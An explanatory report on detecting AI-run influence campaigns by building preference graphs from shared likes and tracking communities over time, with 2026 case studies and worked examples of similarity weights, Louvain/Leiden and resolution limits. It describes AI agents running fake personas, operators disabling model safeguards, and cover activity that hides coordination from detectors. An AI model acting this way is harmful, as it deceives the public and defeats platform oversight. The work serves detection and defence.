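# Detecting AI-run influence campaigns by tracking communities in user preference graphs, and where imitation of human tastes defeats it

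## Coordinated accounts, language models and the idea of a preference graph

Social media platforms record what their users like, vote for and repost. An analyst can use those records to link users who choose the same content, gather the linked users into groups, and follow the groups from week to week. Most groups will be innocent, such as football supporters, home bakers or people who read the same columnist. A few may be the accounts of an influence campaign, an organised effort to shift what people believe, or appear to believe, while hiding who is behind it. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now run such accounts and give each one its own way of writing, so analysts have reason to study what the accounts choose separately from what they write.

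OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a similar definition. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) counts as covert influence operations any deceptive attempts to move public opinion or politics by people who conceal who they are or what they want. The phrase "appear to believe" adds to this definition by covering campaigns that change nobody's mind but can still make a fringe position look popular. Likes and reposts are an obvious way to do this.

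Accounts are coordinated when they act on a common plan, whether people, simple scripts or language models run them. An account is LLM-operated when a language model chooses its posts or actions. An office worker who asks ChatGPT to tidy a paragraph and then posts it by hand does not have an LLM-operated account. An account can be one without the other. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a 2016 campaign on Twitter, ran coordinated accounts with human staff, while a hobbyist's chatbot that acts alone is LLM-operated but not coordinated.

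This is a large part of the case for judging accounts in groups. A detector that examines one account at a time looks for signs of automation, such as posts at every hour of the night or stilted wording. It will miss people paid to post and flag bots run by hobbyists, and it has less to go on when a language model writes fluently. Comparing accounts is a more direct way to assess whether they act independently, which is what the analyst wants to know. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that detecting coordinated behaviour generally relies on finding activity so similar across accounts that they are unlikely to be independent.

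Suppose a site publishes 1,000 articles in a week and every user likes ten of them at random. Two unconnected users will have, on average, 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.1 liked articles in common, and the chance that they share six or more is about three in a hundred billion. Real readers do not pick at random. Front-page stories attract many of them, and people with the same interests like many of the same articles, so large overlaps are much more likely than this calculation suggests. But the calculation does not depend on how the accounts write or whether a person runs them.

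### What AI-run campaigns did in 2026

In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times article, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built campaigns on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. The operators turned the models into agents, programs that can use software and finish tasks on their own. Hundreds of agents then opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. US officials told the paper that this was one of the first times agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, including coordinating its messages. People chose the models and the targets, and in most cases switched off the safeguards that would have made a model refuse.

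Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reprinted by ChinaTechNews, reports that the Iranian accounts posed as everyday Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and anti-Republican views. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. In the same article, Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, points out that operators can run open models on their own hardware, where no company can shut them down. The main place to catch such a campaign is therefore on the platforms, through the traces its accounts leave there.

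It is harder to say how much of this was autonomous. Three weeks before the Times published, Meta had devoted a section of its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) to AI-enabled influence operations. It had also removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts run by actors in Iran, as reported in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram profiles, according to the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group that welcomed the removal. The personas, politics, tagging of journalists and follower count all fit the Times's Iranian case, so the two are probably the same network. If they are, just 35 accounts reached that audience, with an average of more than 2,500 followers for each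 Instagram profile. Meta also describes a much smaller role for AI than the officials did. As worded in JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users*, the network "amplified content (some of which was AI-generated)". The claim that agents did everything comes from officials whom the Times did not name.

One of the Israeli campaigns was larger and seems to have achieved less. The Times's sources attributed it to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm that former employees of the spyware company NSO Group founded in 2023, and an official described thousands of accounts discussing the coming Israeli election. But according to The Jerusalem Post's (2026) summary of the investigation, co-founder Maor Sellek said that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, found that only about 1,000 worked, and handed control to agents it had built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agents commented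 on posts to boost engagement, without much success. Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research. Some of the content supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposed him, so an analyst who sorted accounts by opinion would have put them in opposite camps, though their choice of which posts to comment on might still have linked them.

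OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes two campaigns of a different sort, which the company named "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" and whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. Dark Clark was Russian and worked in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators used a fake persona to control a sham research centre and recruited local staff, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that those employees appear to have produced much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They used it chiefly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind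 "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, and OpenAI put the operation in Category 5, a level no operation it had previously disrupted had reached.

Bogus Bylines was an Iranian operation whose operators invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the operation's articles. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI, as quoted by Antoniuk, said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

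Comparing accounts would probably have picked up little of this. The Iranian articles reached readers through the editors of real outlets. The Russian operators claimed in one case to have used an email address faked to look like a regional education directorate's, as Bot Mutiny recounts. A pattern of shared choices would most likely appear in the Iranian comments, which hardly anyone noticed. The method suits campaigns that need many accounts to push the same material, such as the Iranian operation on Instagram that Meta disrupted in March 2026. Its personas had detailed backstories and befriended American users, and, as The Record reported, a second layer of accounts amplified the posts.

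### Why copied text no longer gives a campaign away

In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues, 22 researchers from computer science, psychology and neighbouring fields, describe something more capable than the crude campaigns of 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. The campaigns the Times described needed little oversight and ran across platforms, but they probably don't meet the rest of the definition.

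They argue that older campaigns amplified a message through rigid scripts and manual scheduling, so many accounts posted the same words at about the same time. Detectors learned to flag copied text and synchronised posting. A language model can word one message in many ways, using the slang of whatever community it is addressing, and its accounts can post at irregular hours, with realistic faces and consistent histories. Both signals therefore weaken, even though the plan behind the accounts is unchanged. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University made much the same point to the Times, saying that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user".

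Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of live traffic for statistically anomalous coordination, with public audits of the detectors. They want the monitoring to examine provenance and behaviour, not the meaning of posts, so that no platform or regulator has to decide what is true. They do not prescribe a preference graph, but they expect swarms to like posts so that a narrative seems widely supported, and each like is a recorded choice that can be compared with everyone else's.

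They acknowledge that genuine grassroots movements also act in bursts, which makes them hard to tell from a swarm, and that attackers could train their agents to reproduce the statistical patterns of a real movement. They do not think anyone can prevent campaigns outright, so they aim to make them more expensive and more likely to be discovered. They also suggest releasing AI agents into synthetic networks to see where detectors fail. The article is a policy argument and does not measure how well such monitoring would work, but experiments with LLM-written campaigns can provide some evidence.

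This work assumes that the campaigns are worth catching, but there is little evidence about their effects. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but holds that their influence on public opinion remains in question. The best-studied precedent, the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, supports that doubt. Schroeder and colleagues cite the finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, which a study of votes and opinions may miss. According to a PC Gamer headline, a Chinese operation that OpenAI described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) achieved "basically nothing".

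However, in an interview for Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* series (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), the psychologist David Rand discussed research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The participants had agreed to these conversations, so the results show what a language model can do once it has a person's attention. A campaign that posts comments must first get that attention. Detecting a coordinated group establishes that accounts acted together, but any claim that they changed minds needs separate evidence.

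### Six users and five articles

In a preference graph, the nodes are users and each edge is weighted by how similar two users' choices of content are. For example, a local news site might have six users and five articles, with the following likes.

| User | Football result | Bread recipe | Dam repairs | Minister's expenses | Call for the minister to resign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | liked | liked | | | |
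| Ben | liked | liked | | | |
| Carla | liked | liked | liked | | |
| Dev | | | liked | liked | liked |
| Elif | | | liked | liked | liked |
| Farid | liked | | | liked | liked |

In a preference graph, each user is a dot, and a line joins two users who liked the same article. The more articles they share, the thicker the line. Each shared like is a co-action, meaning that two accounts did the same thing to the same item. Dev and Elif share three likes, so their line is the thickest, and Farid shares two with each of them. Every pair among Ana, Ben and Carla shares two. Of the nine pairs that cross between these trios, five share a single article and four share none. Carla shares the article on the dam repairs with Dev and Elif, and Farid shares the football result with Ana, Ben and Carla. The graph leaves out the articles themselves and shows two communities, which are groups of users more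 similar to one another than to the rest of the graph. Members of a community need not have met, followed or written to one another. On a real site, the analyst would replace the plain count with a measure of similarity that allows for how active each user is.

The drawing doesn't show whether Dev, Elif and Farid are coordinated. They may be three residents who live near a leaking dam and think poorly of the minister, or they may be accounts run by one operator. Farid's football like could reflect a taste for football, or it could be cover activity, meaning ordinary-looking actions by a campaign account that do not serve the campaign's message. This report uses "imitation" to mean a campaign's deliberate use of cover activity to make its accounts display varied, human-like preferences.

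Suppose Dev and Elif each like 20 more articles, with no overlap between the two sets. They still have three likes in common, but these are now three out of 23 instead of three out of three. An analyst who looks at the proportion will find the pair harder to distinguish from other users. One who estimates how often unconnected users would agree on those particular three articles may still find the match unusual. The disguise also requires each account to make 20 unrelated likes for every three that help the campaign.

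The approach assumes that accounts with a common goal must at some point favour the same content. This almost has to hold when the goal is to make one article or post look popular, because several accounts then have to act on it. The assumption is weaker when a campaign is only meant to spread a mood. Its accounts could then back different articles to the same effect, although no single article would get much of a push, and the analyst would have to compare topics or publishers instead. Evaluating the approach therefore means finding out how much common choice an analyst can detect among thousands of real users with their own tastes, and how much of it a campaign can hide before hiding it takes more effort than the campaign is worth.

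## Building a graph of users who choose the same content

A preference graph starts with a log of what users did. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) records the user, time, type and item of every action. One post can add several lines to the log. If Alice's post contains a hashtag and mentions another user, the log gains one line for each, both with the same time. The analyst then has to decide which of these actions to count.

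### Which actions reveal a preference

Likes and votes show a user's taste most directly. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Bandari, Rahmandad and Roychowdhury, 2013) builds its graph from votes on Balatarin, a mainly Persian-language site where users submit and vote for news articles. It uses votes rather than friendships because people who promote the same political articles probably have similar politics, while friends may not. A repost is usually an endorsement too, and a more public one. Other actions are harder to interpret. People reply to posts they hate, and both sides of an argument may use the same hashtag.

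| Action | What two users probably share if both do it | Who can see which users did it |
|---|---|---|
| Like | Mild approval of an item | The platform, and outsiders on some sites |
| Vote | Approval of an item, or dislike if they vote it down | The platform, and outsiders on a few sites |
| Repost | A wish to spread an item | Usually anyone, if the account is public |
| Link | A wish to send readers to a source, sometimes to mock it | Anyone who can read the post |
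| Hashtag | Interest in a topic, on either side | Anyone who can read the post |
| Reply | Attention to the same post, in agreement or not | Anyone who can read the post |

*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) points out that the activities an analyst models directly affect how much coordination the analysis finds. When Iannucci and colleagues tested older methods on past campaigns, simply counting shared retweets failed to expose the Iranian ones.

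### Who can see the choices

A platform has the full log and a record of which posts it showed to whom, which helps explain why two people liked the same thing. Outsiders see much less, and likes in particular became harder to obtain when X made them private in June 2024. According to Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024), users can still see their own likes, but only a post's author can see who else liked it. Fortune (2024) reported that the number of likes still appears on each post.

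X offers developers a way to retrieve the users who liked a post, but the documentation doesn't make clear whether anyone except the post's author can now use it. It also returns at most 100 users per post. If a post has 1,001 likes and the 100 users are a random selection, only about 1% of the pairs of users who liked it will appear in the data.

Access to other data has also narrowed. X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Bluesky has an open application programming interface (API), through which software can request data, whereas TikTok makes researchers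 apply and X charges for data unless European law requires free access (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Disinformation*). Likes on Bluesky are public, so an outsider can build a graph of them.

The European law, the Digital Services Act, gives researchers one route to publicly accessible data, under Article 40(12), and another to non-public data, under Article 40(4). Both apply only to very large services, which at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that Reddit joined the list of these services in August 2026, so the duties now extend to a major site built on votes. Reddit treats vote manipulation as abuse. It shows each post's score but not who voted, so outsiders need non-public data to look for manipulation in the votes themselves.

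*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives individual users' engagement histories and records of the content each user saw as examples of data that researchers may request. As of mid-September 2026, however, regulators had not approved any application for non-public data, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

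The route for public data works better, but it leaves large gaps. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran one account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They saved more than 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended, then looked for the same posts through the official research APIs. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, and political posts disappeared at about twice that rate. The paper also reports that Meta allowed only 1,000 queries a week, which the comments on a few viral posts could use up.

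Two accounts that followed mostly political content are not enough to establish what share of an entire platform is missing. The direction of the bias is still a problem, because new campaign accounts tend to have few followers and a platform that catches a campaign removes its posts. An outsider's graph is therefore likely to lack some of the accounts it is meant to find.

Researchers' access to X's data should improve soon. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (16 July 2026), X has six months to give eligible researchers free access to public data. One of its paid tiers had cost $5,000 a month. But the law does not define "publicly accessible", and X could reasonably argue that private likes fall outside it. Privacy law is another obstacle. Malkamäki and colleagues note that EU rules require researchers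 to collect only what is strictly necessary, yet anyone looking for unusual accounts also needs data on many ordinary users for comparison.

For now, a platform's staff can build a graph from likes and votes, while most outsiders have to rely on reposts, links, hashtags and replies.

### From users and articles to users alone

From the log, the analyst builds a bipartite graph, which has one set of nodes for users, another for items, and edges only between the two sets. An edge connects each user to every item that user acted on. The analyst then projects the graph onto the users by connecting those who acted on the same item and removing the items, as in the six-user example. Researchers looking for campaigns often call the result a latent coordination network because it can connect accounts that have never interacted.

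Popular items dominate a simple projection. An item that n users chose connects n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so an article with three likes creates three edges and an article with 1,001 likes creates 500,500. A few front-page stories can connect almost everyone on a site. The analyst therefore needs edge weights that separate meaningful overlaps from trivial ones. The analyst should also keep the original graph linking users to items, since the projection doesn't show which items a pair had in common.

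### Three ways to score a pair of users

The simplest way to score the overlap between two users' choices is Jaccard similarity, the number of items they share divided by the number of different items they chose between them. If Gwen and Hal each liked four articles, three of which were the same, they chose five different articles in all, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Bandari and colleagues used this measure. It is easy to compute and explain, but it counts every shared article equally, however popular the article is.

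Counting only how many articles two users both liked ignores how popular each article was. Say the site has 10,000 users, and two of them both liked three articles, which have 3, 11 and 1,001 likes. If users chose at random, the chance that a particular pair would both like the most popular article is about one in 100. For the least popular, it is about one in 17 million. A single match on an article with so few likes is still weak evidence, because the site has about 50 million pairs of users and every article with three likes must connect three of them. Several rare matches between the same two users are much harder to explain by chance.

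TF-IDF, a weighting scheme from text search, takes popularity into account. The name stands for term frequency and inverse document frequency. Here the term frequency is how often a user acted on an item, which is 1 for a like, and the inverse document frequency is log(N/n), where N is the number of users on the site and n is the number who chose the item. Multiplying the two gives each user a list of weights, with a zero for every item the user did not choose. Cosine similarity then compares two users' lists:

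cosine(u, v) = Σ wᵤwᵥ / (√Σ wᵤ² × √Σ wᵥ²)

The sums run over all items, and the result lies between 0 and 1. With logarithms to base 10, the shared articles have weights of 3.52, 2.96 and 1.00. If Gwen's and Hal's remaining articles have 101 likes each, each has a weight of 2.00. The numerator is the sum of the squared shared weights, 22.16. The denominator is larger, 26.15, because each user also liked one article that the other did not. The similarity is 22.16/26.15, or 0.85.

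The physicist Mark Newman devised a third measure in 2001 to describe how closely scientists work together. Two people who wrote a paper with one other author probably collaborated more closely than two people on a list of a thousand. Newman's collaboration weight adds up a small amount for every shared item:

w(u, v) = Σ 1/(n − 1)

Again, n is the number of users who chose the item. The article with three likes adds 0.5 to Gwen and Hal's weight, the article with 11 adds 0.1, and the article with 1,001 adds 0.001, for a total of 0.601. This weight has no upper limit, so its closeness to their Jaccard similarity is a coincidence.

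Ida and Jon also liked four articles each and had three in common, but all three were front-page stories with 1,001 likes each. Their remaining articles again had 101 likes each.

| Pair | Likes on the shared articles | Jaccard | Cosine on TF-IDF | Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwen and Hal | 3, 11 and 1,001 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.601 |
| Ida and Jon | 1,001 on each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.003 |

Jaccard similarity is the same for both pairs. Cosine similarity is about twice as high for Gwen and Hal, and Newman's weight is 200 times as high.

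The larger gap is not always an advantage. Most of Gwen and Hal's Newman weight comes from one obscure article, and two friends who were the only people to like a third friend's post would get even more, a weight of 1. Newman's weight also falls as a campaign grows. If 200 campaign accounts like a post that nobody else likes, each pair gains only 1/199, or about 0.005. The group may still stand out, because each account has 199 such edges and they gain weight with every post the group likes, but an analyst who looks only for strong pairs could miss it. TF-IDF weights fall more slowly as a post becomes more popular, so they suit large groups better.

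Incomplete data can distort both. An analyst who retrieves 100 of the 1,001 people who liked a post, and takes n to be 100, will give each pair about ten times the Newman weight it should have. Using the total the platform displays avoids this error but does not recover the missing pairs.

### Very active users, nearly inactive users and weak edges

Some people like hundreds of articles a week. If one of them likes 400, including all four that Gwen liked, that user's Jaccard similarity with Gwen is only 4/400, or 0.01. This seems right for someone who likes nearly everything, but it also means that unrelated likes can hide a link, as with Dev and Elif. Newman's weight doesn't correct for how many articles a user likes, so a very active user builds up weight with thousands of others and can connect groups that have nothing else in common. The analyst can limit how many actions count for each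 user, or compare each pair's weight with the weight expected by chance for two users that active.

Nearly inactive users cause the opposite problem. All users whose only like is the same front-page story have a Jaccard similarity of 1 with each other. Requiring a minimum level of activity removes them. When Iannucci and colleagues reproduced an older method that looks for identical sequences of hashtags, they kept only accounts that had used at least five different hashtags in a day. But an operator with thousands of cheap accounts may use each of them once, and a minimum will remove those accounts too. Collecting data over a longer period helps only if the operator uses the accounts again.

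Even then, many of the remaining edges will be due to chance. Most researchers delete every edge whose weight is below a threshold, which Malkamäki and colleagues describe as arbitrary. In one test of rapid reposting, Iannucci and colleagues required a weight of at least two, so one quick repost did not connect two accounts.

A disparity filter is less crude than a site-wide threshold because it compares each edge with the user's other edges. Suppose a user has 20 neighbours in the graph and one edge carries 30% of the user's total weight. If the total were split among the 20 edges at random, the chance of that edge getting at least 30% would be 0.7 to the power of 19, or about one in 900, so the analyst keeps it. The strongest edge of a user with little activity can pass this test even when a site-wide threshold would remove it. The analyst can also tighten the threshold in steps and see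 which groups stay connected longest, which gives a degree of coordination instead of a yes or no.

Filtering can make detection worse. Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods on 26 labelled datasets from past information operations, using a score that favours large groups made up mostly of campaign accounts. They tested three of the methods, which find accounts that used the same mention, hashtag or link at about the same time, both with and without an extra filter. All three did worse with the filter. The average rank of the mention-based method worsened from 3.38 to 5.27, and that of the hashtag-based method from 5.58 to 8.88. The filters may have cut campaign accounts off from their groups, and isolated accounts add nothing to the score.

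### Giving more weight to actions close together in time

Two accounts that repost the same obscure article within a minute of each other are more suspicious than two that do so a month apart. Many methods handle this with a fixed time window and ignore any pair of actions that does not fit inside it. Iannucci and colleagues instead let the evidence fade gradually, by adding an exponential decay to Newman's weight:

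w(u, v) = Σ e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

Δt is the time between one user's action and the other user's next action on the same item. The sum includes every such gap for every shared item, so repeated actions add to the weight. β sets how quickly a gap's contribution shrinks as Δt grows.

Suppose β makes the evidence halve every ten minutes, and Gwen and Hal share a hashtag that only one other person used. Without the decay, the hashtag would add 0.5 to their weight. If Gwen used it at 9:00 and Hal at 9:10, it adds half that, 0.25. If Gwen used it again at 9:20, the ten-minute gap after Hal's post adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If Hal had waited until the next day, the hashtag would add practically nothing. If the evidence instead halved once a day, a ten-minute delay would hardly matter, and a full day's delay would still leave 0.25.

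Choosing β therefore means guessing how slowly the campaign's accounts coordinate. To avoid guessing, Iannucci and colleagues try values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one that divides the graph most clearly into communities. But the clearest division may not separate a campaign from everyone else, since ordinary users form communities too. Iannucci and colleagues also warn that their measure of clarity can produce spurious communities when a graph has few edges, and they suggest learning β from the data in some other way. Language models can post at irregular hours, so it makes sense to also keep a version of the graph without decay, in which slow coordination counts as much as fast coordination.

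### One combined graph or a layer for each action

An analyst with several types of action can add the weights together into a single graph, or keep a separate layer for each type, with the same users in every layer. A combined graph is simpler, and faint evidence from likes, links and hashtags can add up in it. Iannucci and colleagues keep the layers apart, mainly because a campaign could otherwise hide its coordination. Its accounts might like hundreds of random posts while pushing one set of hashtags. In a combined graph those likes connect them to crowds of ordinary users, but the hashtag layer is unaffected. Separate layers also avoid treating a like and a repost as equivalent just because they happened at similar times, even though a repost spreads a message far more. Each layer can also have its own β, which is useful if people repost within minutes but reuse a hashtag for weeks.

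This protects only the types of action that a campaign doesn't disguise. If the accounts add random likes, links and hashtags, every layer becomes noisier.

Layers also need a common scale, since a weight of 0.5 may be unusual for links but ordinary for likes. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) scores each pair of accounts separately in each layer against a null model, which describes how the accounts would behave if they acted independently. The score then reflects how surprising the overlap is for that type of action.

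There is modest evidence that using several layers helps. Iannucci and colleagues simulated six coordinated accounts and 40 ordinary ones. When the coordinated accounts took turns being active, a single layer split them into two groups, and adding a second layer reunited them. On the 26 real datasets, the four-layer method had the best average rank for finding large, mostly coordinated groups, at 3.12, but the unfiltered mentions method was close behind at 3.38. Across all six measures, the mentions method ranked slightly better, at 4.74 against 5.10.

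The layered method's main advantage is that analysts don't have to guess which action a campaign will use. Its weakness is that it tends to split campaigns into fragments. The best group it found usually consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts but contained only a small part of the campaign, and single layers sometimes recovered more of it. An analyst who finds such a fragment can look for the rest in the individual layers.

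## Finding communities and following them through time

The two communities in the six-user graph are easy to see. A real site may have tens of thousands of users, most of whom share something with several groups, so the analyst needs a way to score possible divisions of the graph and a program that searches for a good one. An analyst who repeats the search every week or month must also decide whether a community in the new results is the same group as one in the previous results.

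### Scoring a division of the graph

The most popular score is modularity, which compares the weight of the edges inside each community with the weight that chance would put there:

Q = Σ [w/W − (s/2W)²]

The sum runs over the communities, and W is the total weight of all edges in the graph. For each community, w is the total weight of the edges inside it, and s is the sum of its members' edge weights, with edges between two members counted twice. The first term is the share of the graph's weight that lies inside the community. The second is the share that would lie there if all users kept their total edge weight but connected to others at random.

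The edges of the six-user graph have a total weight of 18. The edges among Ana, Ben and Carla have a weight of 6, and their edges to the other trio have a weight of 5, so their s is 2 × 6 + 5 = 17. The edges among Dev, Elif and Farid have a weight of 7, so their s is 2 × 7 + 5 = 19.

Q = [6/18 − (17/36)²] + [7/18 − (19/36)²] = 0.22

If Farid, who liked the football result, joins Ana's group instead, the score falls to 0.11. Putting all six users in one community always gives 0. According to Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, a score above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real communities. They add that random graphs can also score very high, so the analyst should compare the result with a random graph of the same size.

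### How Louvain and Leiden search

Six users can be divided into communities in 203 ways, and 30 users in more than 800 billion trillion. No program can check that many, so analysts use shortcuts that find a good division but not necessarily the best one. The best-known shortcut is the Louvain algorithm, which works as follows.

1. Put every user in a separate community.
2. Visit the users one at a time, and move each to the neighbouring community that raises modularity most. Leave a user in place if no move raises it. Keep visiting until nobody moves.
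3. Turn each community into a single node, add up the edge weights between communities, and repeat step 2 on this smaller graph. Stop when no move raises the score.

Suppose Louvain starts with Ana in the six-user graph. Ana joins Ben because that move raises the score most, and Carla then joins them. Dev joins Elif. Farid, whose edges have a total weight of 4 to that pair and 3 to Ana's trio, joins the pair. Merging the two trios would reduce the score from 0.22 to 0, so the algorithm stops.

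Louvain can put unconnected groups of users in the same community, so an analyst could accuse two sets of accounts of working together when they had no choices in common. This can happen when one user is the only link between two halves of a community. If the algorithm later moves that user to another community, the halves can stay together even though no edge connects them, and step 3 then merges them into a single node that the algorithm cannot split. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

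Their alternative, the Leiden algorithm, adds a step before turning communities into nodes. Within each community, it starts again from single users and merges only those that are well connected. A community whose parts are no longer connected therefore splits into pieces, which can join different communities in the next round. Traag and colleagues proved that every community Leiden produces is connected. Leiden is also faster, because after visiting every user once, it revisits only those whose neighbours have changed community.

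Leiden picks at random among the merges that improve the score, favoring larger improvements, so two runs may give different results. An analyst can run it several times and treat an account's community as uncertain if it keeps changing between runs.

### How a group of 30 accounts disappears

A better search doesn't help when the wrong division has the highest modularity. Merging two communities raises modularity whenever the weight between them exceeds the amount expected by chance, s₁s₂/2W. As the graph grows, W grows too, and the expected weight between two small groups shrinks towards zero. Eventually a single stray edge exceeds this amount, and the highest-scoring division merges the groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy named this the resolution limit.

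Suppose 30 campaign accounts have all liked the same post, all 30 are connected to one another, and every edge in the graph has a weight of 1. The group then has 30 × 29/2 = 435 internal edges. One more edge joins it to another group of the same kind and one joins it to the rest of the graph, so s is 2 × 435 + 2 = 872. The expected number of edges between the two groups is 872²/2W, which is less than the one that exists if the graph has more than about 380,000 edges. In a graph that large, merging the two groups into one community gives a higher modularity.

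That is not a large graph, since a single article with 1,001 likes creates more edges. A bigger community needs more than one stray edge to absorb a small group, because the expected number of edges between them rises with the bigger community's size. But a group that shares popular articles with its neighbours will have many such edges. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) also warns that modularity is extremely sensitive to individual connections, so one chance like can determine whether a small group appears in the results.

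Fortunato and Barthélemy examined a network of 409,687 Amazon products, in which links join items that customers often bought together. Other researchers had divided it into 1,684 communities, and Fortunato and Barthélemy estimated that more than 95% of these were small enough that each could be several groups merged into one. They suggest searching again inside each community. When they did this with a social network of 67 people, its ten communities split into 21. They describe this second search as useful but not safe, because it ignores all links that leave the community.

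Another remedy is to multiply the chance term in the formula by a resolution parameter, γ. A higher γ produces more and smaller communities. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, showed that a low γ merges small groups and a high γ splits large ones. In test networks whose communities varied widely in size, no single value avoided both errors. Tuning γ may therefore not be enough on a site with 30 campaign accounts and several thousand football supporters.

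The Constant Potts Model, another score that Leiden can use, avoids the resolution limit. It requires the density of edges to be at least γ inside a community and below γ between communities, however large the graph is. A campaign whose accounts all like the same posts should meet a high γ that a loose crowd of supporters would not. The analyst still has to choose γ, and a campaign that spreads its likes over many posts will be less dense.

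Edge weights help too, as *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) argues. If the stray edge between the two groups of 30 has a tenth of the weight of each edge inside them, the graph can have about ten times as much total weight before the groups merge. This is another reason to use TF-IDF or Newman's weight.

### Matching communities from one window to the next

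A graph built from a whole year of data can connect people who have nothing to do with each other. *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (2021) gives the example of an account that acts together with a second account early on and with a third much later, for a different reason. The combined graph may place all three in one community. Building a separate graph for each time window prevents this, but the analyst must then match communities across windows.

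The simplest way to follow a community through time is to track where its members go. Suppose a community has 200 users in March. In April, 120 of them are in community A, 50 are in community B, and 30 are inactive. The transition probability from the March community is 120/200 = 0.60 to A and 50/200 = 0.25 to B, and the remaining 0.15 is the share who became inactive. In their study of votes on Balatarin, Bandari and colleagues link each community to the successor with the highest transition probability, which here is A. Counting only the users who remained active raises A's share to 120/170, or 0.71.

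Silent users are common. *Finding Hidden Swing Voters in the 2022 Italian Elections Twitter Discourse* (2024) tracked users across three periods around the election and found that most of those missing from the later periods were inactive. An analyst who ignores silent users can mistake a dying community for a stable one.

Transition probabilities ignore the size of the successor community. Jaccard similarity accounts for it when applied to the communities' members instead of users' likes. A modified Jaccard divides the number of shared members by the size of the smaller community. *A Comparative Study of Different Approaches for Tracking Communities* (He, Tajeuna and colleagues, 2019) describes this measure and others.

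| Successor | Shared members | Transition probability | Jaccard | Modified Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with 150 members | 120 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| B, with 60 members | 50 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| A, if it had 1,000 members | 120 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

An analyst who requires a Jaccard similarity of 0.25 will conclude that the community shrank from 200 to 150 and that B is new. One who requires a modified Jaccard of 0.5 will conclude that it split in two. If A had 1,000 members, the first analyst would conclude that the community had died, and the second that a much larger group had absorbed most of it. This difference matters when the community is a campaign whose accounts have joined a group of ordinary users.

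The threshold of 0.25 comes from Goldberg, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking and Predicting Evolution of Social Communities*. They chose it by tracking random communities as well as real ones. At 0.25, most of the random chains lasted no more than three steps.

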